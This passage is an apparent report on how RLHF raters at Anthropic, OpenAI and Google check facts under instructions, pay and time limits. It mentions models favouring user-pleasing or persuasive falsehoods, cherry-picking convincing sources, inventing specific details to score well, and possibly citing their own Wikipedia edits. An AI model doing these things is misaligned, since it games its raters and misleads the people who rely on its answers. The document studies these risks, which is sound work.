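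Raters can penalize falsehoods they recognize without looking anything up, which may be enough to produce a gain like this, but they can't penalize errors they don't recognize. In an example from Bai and colleagues, their model was asked about the origin of the word "gaol", an old spelling of "jail", and its reply contained small mistakes that most readers would need a reference book to catch. Once errors become that subtle, the researchers write, "they will no longer be penalized appropriately". Bai and colleagues did not expect human feedback to be the best way to make models honest.

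### How accurate the preferred answers were

Anthropic released the helpfulness comparisons publicly. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) checked the preferred answers in a random sample of 50 examples from a filtered part of the dataset and found that more than 40% were inaccurate. With 50 examples, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. The researchers didn't check the rejected answers, so some raters may have correctly chosen the less false of two false replies.

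*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), a study led by Anthropic researchers, analyzed 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons. The researchers had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from these features. The statistical model was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as Anthropic's large preference model. With everything else equal, raters favored truthful answers, but they also favored answers that matched the user's beliefs and biases. Matching the user was consistently among the strongest predictors, although no single feature changed the probability that raters chose an answer by more than about six percentage points.

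In this dataset the user and the rater were the same person, so an answer that matched the user's beliefs usually matched the rater's, except when the rater was playing a role. The result is therefore some evidence that raters judged answers by their own beliefs, although GPT-4 decided which answers were truthful and could have made mistakes.

Sharma and colleagues also ran a new test with 266 misconceptions, including the claim that people use ten percent of their brains. For each one, five crowdworkers chose between an answer that explained why the claim was wrong and a persuasive answer that supported it. Anthropic restricted their internet access and told them not to check facts with outside sources, because it wanted to study people judging topics they don't know well. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions. No comparison group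 could search the web, so the test can't show how much searching would have helped.

The preference model for Claude 2, trained partly on the 2022 data, did worse. It favored the persuasive falsehood over a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. Against a full explanation it usually chose the truth, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the falsehood 45% of the time. The same model selected truthful answers more often when the researchers put a request for factual accuracy before the conversation. It seems to have had some information about truth that it used only when prompted, much like the students who accepted fewer familiar falsehoods when asked to judge truth first.

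### What Anthropic has published since

Anthropic has disclosed much less about its later raters. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of a December 2025 index of AI developers, gave the company no credit for disclosing what it tells or pays its raters. The reviewers knew of the instructions in the older research papers but could not tell whether Anthropic still used them. The public therefore can't know whether Anthropic's current raters have to look claims up.

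The available details concern evaluation or specialized work. In Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum* (June 2024), raters who compared finished models received task-specific instructions, and experts judged answers in fields such as law and finance. To measure invented facts, Anthropic now asks its models questions on 41 subjects without web access and marks each answer right, wrong or declined. Under this test, admitting ignorance is better than guessing wrong, a distinction the 2022 preference model failed to make in its three confident errors.

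Some raters are still paid by the task. In June 2026 the technology site dev.ua relayed a Business Insider report on software engineers who compare outputs of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, through the data company Snorkel AI. Two of them said they earned $280 per task, which took about an hour, and that some submissions needed further approval. The engineers can at least run the code to see whether it works.

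## OpenAI's WebGPT, 2021: hourly pay, ten minutes and sources supplied with the answer

A rater comparing two explanations of why leaves change color can't test them by running them, as an engineer can with code. OpenAI tried to give raters another way to check answers by building WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and quoted what it found. According to *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), the quotations let raters judge accuracy "without engaging in a difficult and subjective process of independent research". Raters decided whether the evidence supplied with an answer supported its claims, rather than whether the claims were true.

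### How the model supplied its evidence

WebGPT used a simplified, text-only browser, giving one command at a time, such as searching Microsoft's Bing, following a link, scrolling, or quoting a passage. The browser saved each quoted passage with its page title and web domain. When the model stopped browsing, it received the question and the saved passages and wrote an answer with numbered citations. It could not answer without at least one passage.

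Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. OpenAI collected about 6,000 demonstrations, in which people answered questions using the same browser, and about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of model-written answers. It trained the reward model on about 16,000 of the comparisons and kept the rest for evaluation.

Reading a supplied passage counts as checking. The design should raise *c* in the earlier formula, the share of raters who check, because the evidence is already on the screen. But *d*, the chance that a check finds the truth, now depends on which passages the model picks.

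### The seven steps

OpenAI gave raters this procedure for each pair of answers:

1. Read the question. If it makes no sense or nobody should answer it, flag it and skip the rest.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate the trustworthiness of any references the answer relies on.
4. Mark each claim in the answer for how well supported it is and how relevant it is to the question.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second answer.
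6. Compare the two answers on unsupported information, irrelevant information, the usefulness of information with different levels of support, and coherence.
7. Weigh everything up and rate which answer is more useful overall, on a five-point scale.

For the last step, raters were to use their best judgment but consider the following, roughly in this order:

1. whether the answer contains unsupported information;
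2. whether it answers the core question;
3. whether it gives other helpful information;
4. how coherent it is, and whether it has citation errors;
5. how much irrelevant information it contains, which could count for more in extreme cases.

The raters who produced InstructGPT's training data put helpfulness first, while WebGPT's raters gave more weight to whether an answer contained unsupported information than to whether it addressed the question. They could therefore prefer a well-sourced answer that failed to address the question to a direct one that added an unsupported claim.

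OpenAI trained the reward model only on the final rating, after merging "much better" with "better". The researchers also tried training the model to predict some of the other marks, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy.

For most of the project, OpenAI required raters to complete every step on only one comparison in ten and let them skip everything except the final rating on the rest. Toward the end, it made the ratings for unsupported information and coherence compulsory on every comparison, and it removed the flags in step 1 because it thought raters were overusing them. Nakano and colleagues do not report how often raters completed the optional steps, so for much of the data, raters could have picked a favorite answer without marking any claims.

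### Pay, time and agreement

OpenAI hired 10 contractors through Upwork and 46 through Surge AI, a data-labeling company. The five most productive supplied about half the data. Most contractors had at least an undergraduate degree. The contractors received a video and a detailed instruction document, and started with a paid trial of a few hours, during which OpenAI checked their work by hand.

OpenAI paid raters by the hour rather than by the task. Each comparison took about 10 minutes on average, and the full set took roughly 3,600 hours. Nakano and colleagues acknowledged the conventional view that labeling tasks should be quick and repeatable, but saw no straightforward way to split theirs into much simpler ones. Raters would probably have needed far longer to research every claim from scratch.

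OpenAI also surveyed the contractors about the job, and in the vast majority of responses they said the pay was fair. It asked them what shortcuts they had found for working faster. Their answers would show whether raters skipped the references, but the paper reports only the survey's numerical ratings.

To measure consistency, the researchers completed about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every rater. Researchers and raters agreed 74% of the time, and pairs of raters agreed 73%. If one person chose an answer and the other marked a tie, OpenAI counted half an agreement. Anthropic's researchers and raters agreed about 63% of the time on its 2022 helpfulness data.

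Nakano and colleagues argue that supplying sources improves agreement because it is easier to specify a clear procedure for judging whether sources support a claim than for judging whether the claim is true. That is plausible, but no group of WebGPT raters judged the same answers without sources. Anthropic's raters also had different questions, training and instructions, so the gap between 63% and 74% can't be credited to sources alone. Even when agreement is high, raters may be agreeing on a myth they all believe.

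### When a myth passes as common knowledge

OpenAI told raters to count a claim as supported if a reliable reference backed it up or if it was common knowledge. Without the common-knowledge exception, answers would need citations even for obvious facts, such as that people sleep at night. But it also has raters judging by belief again, because they have to decide from memory what everyone knows.

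Nakano and colleagues used the question "Which part of the tongue detects sweetness?" in a small test of how the model handles misconceptions. Every area of the tongue with taste buds can detect all the basic tastes, but many people learned from a diagram that the tip tastes sweetness and the back tastes bitterness.

One answer might say, without a citation, that the tip of the tongue detects sweetness, and then cite a medical website for a correct description of taste buds. Another might say that the whole tongue can detect sweetness and quote a university page that calls the tongue map a myth.

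A rater who believes the map could mark its claim as common knowledge, and therefore supported. The rest of the first answer has a source, as does the second answer, so the rater finds no unsupported information in either and the top criterion doesn't separate them. The next criterion is whether the answer addresses the core question. The user asked for a part of the tongue and the first answer names one, so the rater can choose it while following every instruction.

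The main advantage of supplying sources is that the quoted passage in the second answer may change the rater's mind. If 60 of 100 raters believe the claim about the map and the passage persuades half of them otherwise, the first answer gets 30 votes. If the second answer is vague and quotes nothing about the map, the first could get all 60. Without the exception, all 100 raters should mark the uncited claim as unsupported, whatever they believe.

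The exception therefore makes familiar falsehoods easier to accept than surprising truths. A rater who believes the tongue map will accept it without a source but demand one for the correct statement that the whole tongue can taste sweetness.

How much this harmed WebGPT is unclear. The model wrote its answers from quoted passages, so most of its claims probably had some source. Nakano and colleagues do not report how often raters relied on the exception.

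### Raters who had to search for themselves

OpenAI also ran an evaluation in which raters received no sources. It compared WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted answers on Reddit. Reddit answers rarely include citations, so OpenAI removed WebGPT's citations and references to make the two look more alike. It also hired new contractors who had not seen the detailed instructions, because real users might not share its criteria.

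The new instructions fit on a page. Raters compared the answers for accuracy, coherence and overall usefulness. For accuracy, OpenAI asked them to use a search engine to check claims "that aren't obvious to you", and warned that answers might contain subtle errors or fabricated information. It told them not to click any links in the answers.

This clearly asks raters to check facts, but like Lambert's advice to research unfamiliar topics, it doesn't prompt them to check false claims they already believe. Someone who learned the tongue map at school finds it obvious and has no reason to search.

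Suppose again that 60 of 100 raters believe the map and don't search, while the other 40 doubt it and search. If a manager saw 40% of raters searching and assumed that four in five searches succeed, the earlier formula would predict that the map wins 41% of comparisons. It would actually win 60%, the same as if nobody had searched. OpenAI's warning about subtle errors may have prompted some believers to check, but the paper does not report how many raters searched or what they looked up.

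Instructions could avoid this problem by requiring raters to check claims chosen without regard to confidence, such as the central claim in each answer or two claims picked at random.

Raters preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to the Reddit answers 69% of the time. In a separate evaluation using the full seven-step procedure, they preferred the model's answers to those of OpenAI's human demonstrators 56% of the time. Because the model faced different opponents, these figures can't show whether raters judge better with supplied sources or with a search engine. Testing that would take experiments that vary only the raters' access to evidence. Nakano and colleagues considered the comparison with demonstrators more meaningful, partly because judging facts without references often takes expertise, even with a search engine.

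### Truthfulness results

On TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions, 75% of the best WebGPT model's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. WebGPT models of every size beat the GPT-3 models on both measures. The test counts refusals as truthful. With one of the two prompts OpenAI tried, GPT-3 answered "I have no comment" to 49% of questions, while WebGPT almost always tried to answer.

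GPT-3 was asked what happens if you smash a mirror. With one prompt it predicted seven years of bad luck, and with the other it declined to comment. WebGPT said that you might cut yourself and might make people angry with you. But when asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish would bring success, WebGPT replied that a wish can come true "by the power of thought". The researchers chose these examples to show a success and a failure, and noted that the model sometimes quoted highly unreliable sources.

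OpenAI's researchers attributed WebGPT's improvement over GPT-3 to Bing's filtering of search results and to their instructions to prefer reliable sources. The evaluation cannot separate these two effects or isolate the effect of the raters. GPT-3 had no browser, so WebGPT might have done better even if its raters had ignored the references.

### What OpenAI's researchers doubted

It is easier for raters to judge whether a source supports a claim than whether the claim is true, but a supported claim can still be false. Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure rewards models for cherry-picking references that raters will find convincing, even if those references do not fairly represent the evidence. If nine pages call the tongue map a myth and one presents it as fact, a model can quote that one, and the rater will see a matching source without learning about the other nine.

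The researchers saw early signs of this when WebGPT accepted the assumptions behind questions. They wrote 60 questions about 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions, phrasing each topic in a skeptical, a neutral and a believing way. One believing question was "How can I learn to use more than 10 percent of my brain?" The believing questions tended to get inaccurate answers more often, though the researchers thought the sample too small for firm conclusions. The models rejected the mistaken beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and larger models rejected them more often than smaller ones.

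Cherry-picking will probably become a bigger problem as models get better at finding convincing passages. Nakano and colleagues suggested debate, in which models look for evidence for and against a claim, so that the rater sees both sides. They also warned that a model able to fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia and then cite its own edit. WebGPT could only search and follow existing links.

Raters also struggled to spot subtle hallucinations, false statements that look plausible at a glance. Nakano and colleagues believed that WebGPT produced fewer of them than GPT-3, but did not test this directly because raters found them so hard to detect. The paper does not specify whether those raters could see sources. WebGPT's remaining errors were typically mistakes in paraphrasing or combining information. A rater can catch such a mistake by comparing the sentence closely with the cited passage,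 but may miss it by only glancing at the citation.

### Do people open citations or count them?

WebGPT's design helps only if raters read the sources. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that most people don't when nobody requires it.

Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary in 1% of visits to pages with such a summary. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and rated how much they trusted its answers. They checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or about 10%. Even holding the mouse over a citation to see its web address counted as checking.

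These people were not judging answers for a living, so their habits may be a poor guide to raters'. In a study by Ouyang and Narechania (2026), *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, twelve undergraduates had a task closer to a rater's. The researchers asked them to study answers from nine AI systems and evaluate their accuracy, without mentioning the references. The students' click rate was only about 12% even on ChatGPT, the system whose references they used most. They often agreed with an answer without looking at its sources. The study is small, but it suggests that asking people to judge accuracy doesn't by itself make them open links.

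People report more checking in surveys. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), many of the 1,503 Americans surveyed said they checked AI output, for example against other online resources. They may overstate a habit they consider responsible, or check only the answers that matter to them. *GhostCite* (2026), a study of fabricated references in research papers, surveyed 30 peer reviewers, and 23 said they did not thoroughly check references.

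Citations affect people's judgment even when unread. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), which reports an experiment with 4,927 US adults, found that adding reference links to AI search answers raised trust in the answers. The increase was the same whether the links were valid or the researchers had replaced them with broken or made-up ones. Ding and colleagues' participants also trusted answers more when they included citations, even random ones, although they trusted answers with valid citations more than those with random ones. One citation raised trust as much as five. When participants checked random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations.

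Two studies have used votes on public sites to measure how citations affect people's choices between answers, rather than their trust ratings. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analyzed about 12,000 votes by members of the public on answers from AI systems with web search. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, collected more than 20,000 votes on answers to scientific questions, initially from 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and completed an hour of training. Both teams used an AI model to judge whether each citation supported the answer, then estimated how citations changed the odds of winning a vote. In the table, a positive number means that more citations of that kind went with more wins.

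| Feature of the answer | Miroyan and colleagues: general public | Zhao and colleagues: mostly trained researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | +0.209 | +0.039 |
| Supporting citations | +0.29 | +0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | +0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting citations) |
| Contradicting citations | No significant effect | Counted with irrelevant citations |

The public rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, while the researchers penalized irrelevant or contradicting citations and gave little weight to the total number of citations. The two groups differed in expertise, training and subject matter, so the results don't show which of these caused the difference. They also don't prove that the researchers opened the papers, because a specialist can often tell from a title that a paper is irrelevant to the claim.

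Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalyzed 12,249 of the researchers' votes, taking account of the length and content of the answers. Voters slightly preferred answers that drew on a wider range of sources but had fewer citations in total. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons by annotators with doctoral-level training, answers lost votes when the citations in the text did not match the reference list, an error readers can see without opening a source. All these voting results are correlations, so they do not show that any of these features caused an answer to win.

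How an interface presents sources may matter as much as who reads them. *When Should I Trust This* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which people often ignored sources they had to click to see, but engaged more when the evidence appeared on the page itself, such as in a dropdown. In another study it describes, people who verified sources became better at deciding when to rely on an AI answer, although some still relied on it too much.

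Hou and colleagues recommend that developers give raters clear criteria for citations and tools that bring up the key passages. OpenAI had done much of this for WebGPT in 2021. It showed raters quoted passages beside each answer and listed unsupported information first among the criteria. It also paid raters for the time they spent reading, but for most of the project it required them to mark individual claims in only one comparison in ten.

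## Google's contract raters, 2023 to 2025: a few minutes per answer

WebGPT's raters and Google's raters both earned an hourly wage. WebGPT's raters spent about ten minutes on each comparison, but some of Google's had three minutes or less. Google's raters judged answers from Bard, the chatbot that Google opened to 180 countries and territories in May 2023 and renamed Gemini in 2024. Google hired them through outside companies, including Appen, Accenture and GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi.

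OpenAI and Anthropic described their raters in research papers. The public knows about Google's mainly from leaked documents, workers who talked to journalists and Congress, and Google's replies. The documents are the firmest evidence, but they don't cover everything, and Google disputes some of what the workers say.

### The leaked instructions, 2023

Workers gave Bloomberg copies of their instructions. Alba (2023), in *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, called the instructions convoluted and reported that workers had as little as three minutes to audit some answers.

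Raters judged how helpful an answer was under six-point guidelines, which covered criteria including specificity, coherence and how fresh the information was. They also had to make sure answers did not contain "inaccurate, deceptive, or misleading information". Google told them to judge this from "your current knowledge or quick web search", and added, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check".

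Google's instruction therefore let raters rely on memory alone, and the deadline encouraged them to. OpenAI, by contrast, had told the raters who compared WebGPT with Reddit to look up claims that weren't obvious to them.

The guidelines also included a sample answer to the question "Who is Michael Jackson?" The answer dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. Google described the date as "verifiably incorrect" but "minor in the context of answering the question".

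There is a reasonable case for this. Someone who asks who Michael Jackson was mainly wants to know that he was a famous singer, and a rater with three minutes should spend them on the claims that matter most. OpenAI similarly let InstructGPT's raters choose a much more helpful answer over a slightly more truthful one. But Google's guidelines also told raters to look for specificity. If raters reward an answer for giving dates and hardly penalize wrong ones, a model can raise its score by inventing dates. Alex Hanna, a former Google AI ethicist, told Alba that the approach could make such systems better at seeming to give correct details.

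Google asked for more evidence in other tasks. Raters often had to decide whether an answer contained verifiable evidence, and one example in the instructions discussed evidence a rater could use to find the right dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Google was therefore asking raters to check facts, but checking a dose is hard without medical training because the right dose depends on the patient's condition and kidney function, and a page with a single number may mislead. Workers told Alba that they assessed answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without specific expertise.

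### What raters said about time and pay

Google moved some of these raters from judging search results to judging chatbot answers in January 2023, according to Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*, which summarized a report by Insider. They saw a prompt and two answers and had 60 seconds to several minutes to pick the better one. Some said they guessed, especially on technical subjects, because they had no time to research the answers. One described the problem as "three hours of research to complete a 60-second task".

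Reading alone can use up such a time limit. At about 240 words a minute, a rater needs the whole 60 seconds to read two 120-word answers. With three minutes and two 200-word answers, a rater has 80 seconds left to search, read the results, and decide.

The best-known of these raters is Ed Stackhouse, who worked for Appen and belonged to the Alphabet Workers Union. He wrote to Congress in May 2023 that the speed of the work could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the published record of a hearing, lists his letter, dated the day before the hearing.

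Stackhouse later told The Register that raters could get two minutes for something that would take 15, according to Fortune (2023). In the Alphabet Workers Union's *Statement from Ed Stackhouse*, issued in September 2023, he spoke of two or three minutes for a task that takes ten minutes to verify. These are one man's estimates, and he was campaigning for better conditions, but the short limits themselves match the leaked documents and what other raters told Insider.

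He also said that an automated system could lock slow raters out of their accounts, leaving them without paid work until someone dealt with the problem days or weeks later. Raters could hand back a task whose limit was too short, but handing back too many could also trigger a lockout. He said most raters judged as accurately as they could in the time they had.

Alba reported that pay started at $14 an hour. Stackhouse earned $14.50 and said Google excluded workers like him from the $15 minimum it advertised for its extended workforce.

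Raters also had reason to be careful about complaining. In June 2023 Appen dismissed six of them, including Stackhouse, citing "business conditions." The Alphabet Workers Union's *Workers Behind Google Search & Bard Results Illegally Fired for Speaking Out* (2023) announced charges against Google and Appen. Appen reinstated all six before the end of the month.

### Google's reply

Google told Bloomberg that it did extensive testing and training, with feedback processes meant to emphasize factuality and reduce bias, and that it had other ways of improving accuracy besides raters. On the complaints themselves, it made these points:

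- Some workers who worried about accuracy may have been judging tone, presentation or other attributes instead.
- Raters use a sliding scale on purpose, because it gives more precise feedback for improving the models.
- The ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models".
- The raters were wrong to say that an AI system flagged them for exceeding time targets, and Appen was responsible for all performance reviews.
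- Google did not employ the raters. Its suppliers did, and they set pay, benefits, hours and task assignments.

The point about tone is plausible for some tasks, since a rater who only has to say which answer sounds friendlier doesn't need to look anything up. But it doesn't fit the six-point guidelines, which listed inaccurate information among the things raters had to watch for. Raters also couldn't easily tell which kind of task they had. They told Alba that they didn't know where the answers came from or where their feedback went, and that they could reach Google only through a comment box on each task. OpenAI's InstructGPT raters, by contrast, could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

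The ratings could have had a large indirect impact even if Google's statement about direct impact is true. In RLHF, ratings reach the language model only through the reward model. The statement would also be true if Google used ratings only to evaluate finished models, but raters' beliefs could still influence which version of the chatbot it released. Google's remark that the scale gives better feedback "to improve these models" suggests that the ratings had some effect.

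Google and the raters disagree about automatic flagging. Stackhouse repeated his account two months after Google disputed it, but the evidence for lockouts is only workers' testimony, while documents also support the deadlines. In September 2023, members of Congress wrote to AI companies that workers who screen out dangerous chatbot answers may have little time to assess them (Senator Markey's office, 2023).

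### How a timer can act like a piece rate

Raters paid by the hour should not lose money by checking facts, as they would at a piece rate. At $14.50 an hour, a rater earns the same for six careful ten-minute checks as for twenty three-minute ratings.

That holds only as long as the rater keeps getting work. A rater who normally works 29 hours a week at $14.50 an hour would lose $420.50 in a week's lockout. Suppose that rater spends ten minutes on a three-minute task. Under an equivalent piece rate of 72.5 cents per task, the seven extra minutes would cost about $1.69. Under hourly pay with a timer, the average loss is the same if the overrun adds about a 1 in 250 chance of a week's lockout. If the added chance is 1 in 100, the average loss is $4.21, and the hourly rater has more reason to avoid a long check than the rater on a piece rate.

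The probabilities are invented, and only Appen or Google could supply real ones. Raters don't know them either, since Stackhouse and others said the grading of their work was mysterious. A rater who can't tell how often it is safe to go over the time limit may never do it.

Unpaid waiting can also bring hourly pay closer to payment by the task, because the wage then covers only the minutes when a worker has a task open. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* presents a survey by the Alphabet Workers Union and the advocacy group TechEquity of 160 US data workers, some of them Google raters. Two-thirds said they spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available.

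Under a piece rate, even clicking a link lowers a rater's hourly pay. Under a timer, a rater who reads both answers in 90 seconds can spend another 90 seconds checking them without losing pay. A timer should therefore discourage long checks but mostly not quick ones. It would hardly have stopped Anthropic's raters from testing dead links, but it would stop someone from reading a drug's prescribing information or a state law. Under a piece rate, a determined rater could spend ten minutes on that reading and accept lower pay.

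Lockouts could also change who does the rating. If raters who check facts are slower, and slow raters lose access more often, the remaining raters will check less on average, even if none of them change their habits.

### Google ends the option to skip, 2024

By 2024 GlobalLogic was supplying raters for Gemini, many of them with advanced degrees. The Christian Science Monitor interviewed half a dozen people who had worked there for *These English PhDs helped train Google’s AI bot*. In testimony that seven others signed, one worker described a workload of close to "a thousand tasks a day", or about 29 seconds per task over an eight-hour day. Another worker said that she and a team of four completed 12,000 tasks in four days. If four people shared them equally, each had about 38 seconds per task in an eight-hour day.

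Nobody can research a claim at that speed, but not all of these tasks required research. Hayes Hightower Cooper, a former English teaching assistant, rated answers on qualities such as grammar, clarity and sensitivity, which supports Google's statement that raters judge more than accuracy. But he also worked on a question about which of two cricketers was better. Another worker, Allison Harbin, alleged that Reddit comments and YouTube videos counted as valid sources. If so, a rater could follow the instructions and still confirm a false claim, which would lower *d*, the chance that a check finds the truth.

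Until December 2024, GlobalLogic's raters could decline some prompts they didn't understand. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, drawing on a TechCrunch report about internal guidance, compared the old and new rules:

| | Guidance for a prompt outside the rater's expertise |
|---|---|
| Before | Raters without "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" should "please skip this task" |
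| After | "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge" |

Raters now had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they lacked knowledge of the field. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form. One contractor objected that skipping had seemed to be a way to improve accuracy by passing the task to somebody better qualified.

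Google told Engadget that raters do many kinds of work across its products and give useful feedback on style and format as well as content. It said their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, in aggregate, help measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the change wouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, since raters were to rate only the parts they understood. Google also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a new test of whether a model's answers are accurate to the material supplied with the question. That test can catch an answer that misreports a document, but it is less useful for a medical question asked without one.

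### What a forced rating does to the data

Suppose 100 raters see two answers to a question about tax law, one true and one false. Ten know the subject and choose the true answer 90% of the time. The other 90 don't know which answer is true and have no time to find out. The table uses these invented numbers and the same formula for the score gap as before.

| Who rates | Comparisons the true answer wins | Score gap in its favor |
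|---|---|---|
| The ten who know; the others skip | 90% | +2.20 |
| Everyone; the others guess at random | 54% | +0.16 |
| Everyone; the others pick the false answer 60% of the time | 45% | −0.20 |

Random guessing removes most of the reward for being right. The last row is worse, and a small bias is enough to produce it, because the false answer wins once the 90 choose it more than about 54% of the time. That might easily happen if the false answer is the more confident one, since Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers.

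A developer can't tell from the finished data which ten of the 100 choices came from raters who knew the answer. The notes in which raters admit they don't know the field could solve this. If Google discards those raters' accuracy ratings and keeps their format ratings, it loses little compared with the old rule and gains some feedback on style. Google's statement to Engadget did not mention the notes.

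It also matters whether raters mark each quality separately. Someone with no medical training can tell which of two answers about lisinopril has the clearer layout. If the form asks only for an overall preference and the clearer answer gives the wrong dose, the rater chooses that answer for its layout, and the reward model learns to prefer the wrong dose. A sliding scale reduces this problem if unsure raters stay near the middle and the developer gives those ratings little or no weight, as Anthropic did in 2022 when it dropped the weakest preferences.

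Letting raters skip prompts also has drawbacks. If one rater in ten can judge a prompt and the company assigns prompts at random, an average of ten raters must open it before one keeps it. Raters may also claim to lack expertise to avoid tedious work.

An option to skip also does little about popular myths, because people who believe a myth don't think they lack expertise. In the earlier example, where half the raters believe a myth, 71% of the choices went to the myth when raters with no idea skipped the task. If those raters had to guess at random, it would still get 65%. Forced ratings do the most harm on specialist questions, where most people know they don't know the answer and a few could give the right one.

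### Shorter timers, 2025 and after

In 2025, raters told reporters that the limit on their tasks had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, and for some of them to five. Fifteen minutes is longer than the average WebGPT comparison took and far longer than the 2023 limits, but these times are hard to compare. WebGPT's raters had quoted sources in front of them, and a task can include long answers and written explanations as well as a choice.

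A shorter time limit mostly reduces the time for checking facts, because raters still have to read the task and fill it in. If that takes ten minutes, a 30-minute limit leaves 20 minutes for looking things up and a 15-minute limit leaves five, so halving the limit removes three-quarters of the checking time. A five-minute limit is too short even to read the task and fill it in. Measuring how much accuracy raters lose at each step would take experiments that change only the deadline.

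The union survey suggests that workers outside Google also face short time limits. More than half of the workers who had an estimated time for each task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Unions have an interest in such findings, and unhappy workers may have been more likely to respond.

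Pay had risen by then, at least for GlobalLogic's direct employees. Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, reported a starting wage of $16 an hour for generalists and $20 or more for "super raters", who did the same kind of work but usually had a master's or doctoral degree. Workers hired through staffing agencies made about two-thirds as much as their colleagues. Higher pay attracts better-educated raters, but a doctorate in English doesn't help much with a question about tax law. Under the December 2024 guidance, raters were not supposed to skip such questions.

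Raters were also losing the chance to check facts quickly by asking a knowledgeable colleague. In early 2025 GlobalLogic banned the use of its social channels during working hours, two weeks after union members had used them to circulate a survey on pay and conditions. Fraizer reports that the company also forbade content moderators to ask one another too many questions, while expecting them to be 97% accurate. Moderators decide whether material is hateful or violent, so that target does not measure fact-checking. GlobalLogic declined to comment.

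Google told Fraizer that these workers were employees of Hitachi, which was responsible for their employment conditions. In April 2026 the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces the right to unionize, rejected a similar argument about a different group. *Google Will Appeal NLRB's Joint Employer Ruling* (Smith, 2026) reported that the board found Google was a joint employer with Accenture Flex and ordered Google to bargain with the Alphabet Workers Union. Google and the union both appealed the decision within two weeks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Tries for Circuit Lottery Win in NLRB Joint Employer Case* (2026). The order covers writers and analysts at Accenture, so GlobalLogic's raters would need their own ruling before they could make Google negotiate over their timers.

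## Experiments on time limits

A deadline leaves a rater less time to look things up, and it may also change how they think about the material. Psychologists have tested the second effect by comparing hurried judgments with unhurried ones. None of these experiments had people compare AI answers, so each result applies to some kinds of rating work better than others.

### Ten seconds to judge an argument

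Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether one believes its conclusion. For example, the argument "all flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers" looks sound because its conclusion is true. But it is invalid, since the same reasoning would show that cats, which also need water, are flowers.

*On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) reports three experiments with short logical arguments called syllogisms. Logic and belief both had large effects on people's judgments. Belief had more influence when the argument was invalid, so a believable conclusion was most likely to mislead people when the reasoning was bad.

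One explanation is that a fast, automatic process suggests an answer based on belief, and a slower, effortful one may then correct it by working through the logic. If so, hurrying people should cut off the correction. Evans and Curtis-Holmes tested this in 2005 by having people judge syllogisms either in the usual way or within 10 seconds. Under the deadline, people showed more belief bias and made fewer logically correct decisions. Both effects were substantial and statistically significant.

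Later work has cast doubt on the explanation. Shubert, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) point to a 2009 study by Evans, Handley and Bacon in which showing people problems for a shorter time did not increase belief bias. Thompson and colleagues (2018) argue that people can quickly reach answers based on either belief or logic. Hurry therefore sometimes pushes people toward their beliefs, but not reliably.

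A person judging a syllogism has all the information they need on the page, and their beliefs only interfere. The most similar rating job is the one OpenAI gave WebGPT's raters, who decided whether a quoted passage supported a claim. A hurried rater who believes that the tip of the tongue tastes sweetness may mark that claim as supported even though the passage is about something else. The syllogism experiments are much less relevant to raters who would have to find a passage themselves.

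### Seven seconds to judge a headline

Judging a headline is more like judging a factual claim, because the reader has to compare it with what they know about the world. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, recruited 1,635 people on Mechanical Turk, 1,012 of them for the main experiment on political news. Each person saw 16 headlines that had appeared on social media. Eight were true and eight were false, and each set had four headlines favorable to Republicans and four favorable to Democrats. Participants judged whether each headline accurately described something that had happened.

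One group answered once for each headline and took as long as they liked. The other group answered twice. For the first answer, they had seven seconds, the average time people took to read a headline in an earlier test, and they had to remember a pattern of five dots while they read. They then saw the headline again and gave a final answer, with no deadline and no dots to remember.

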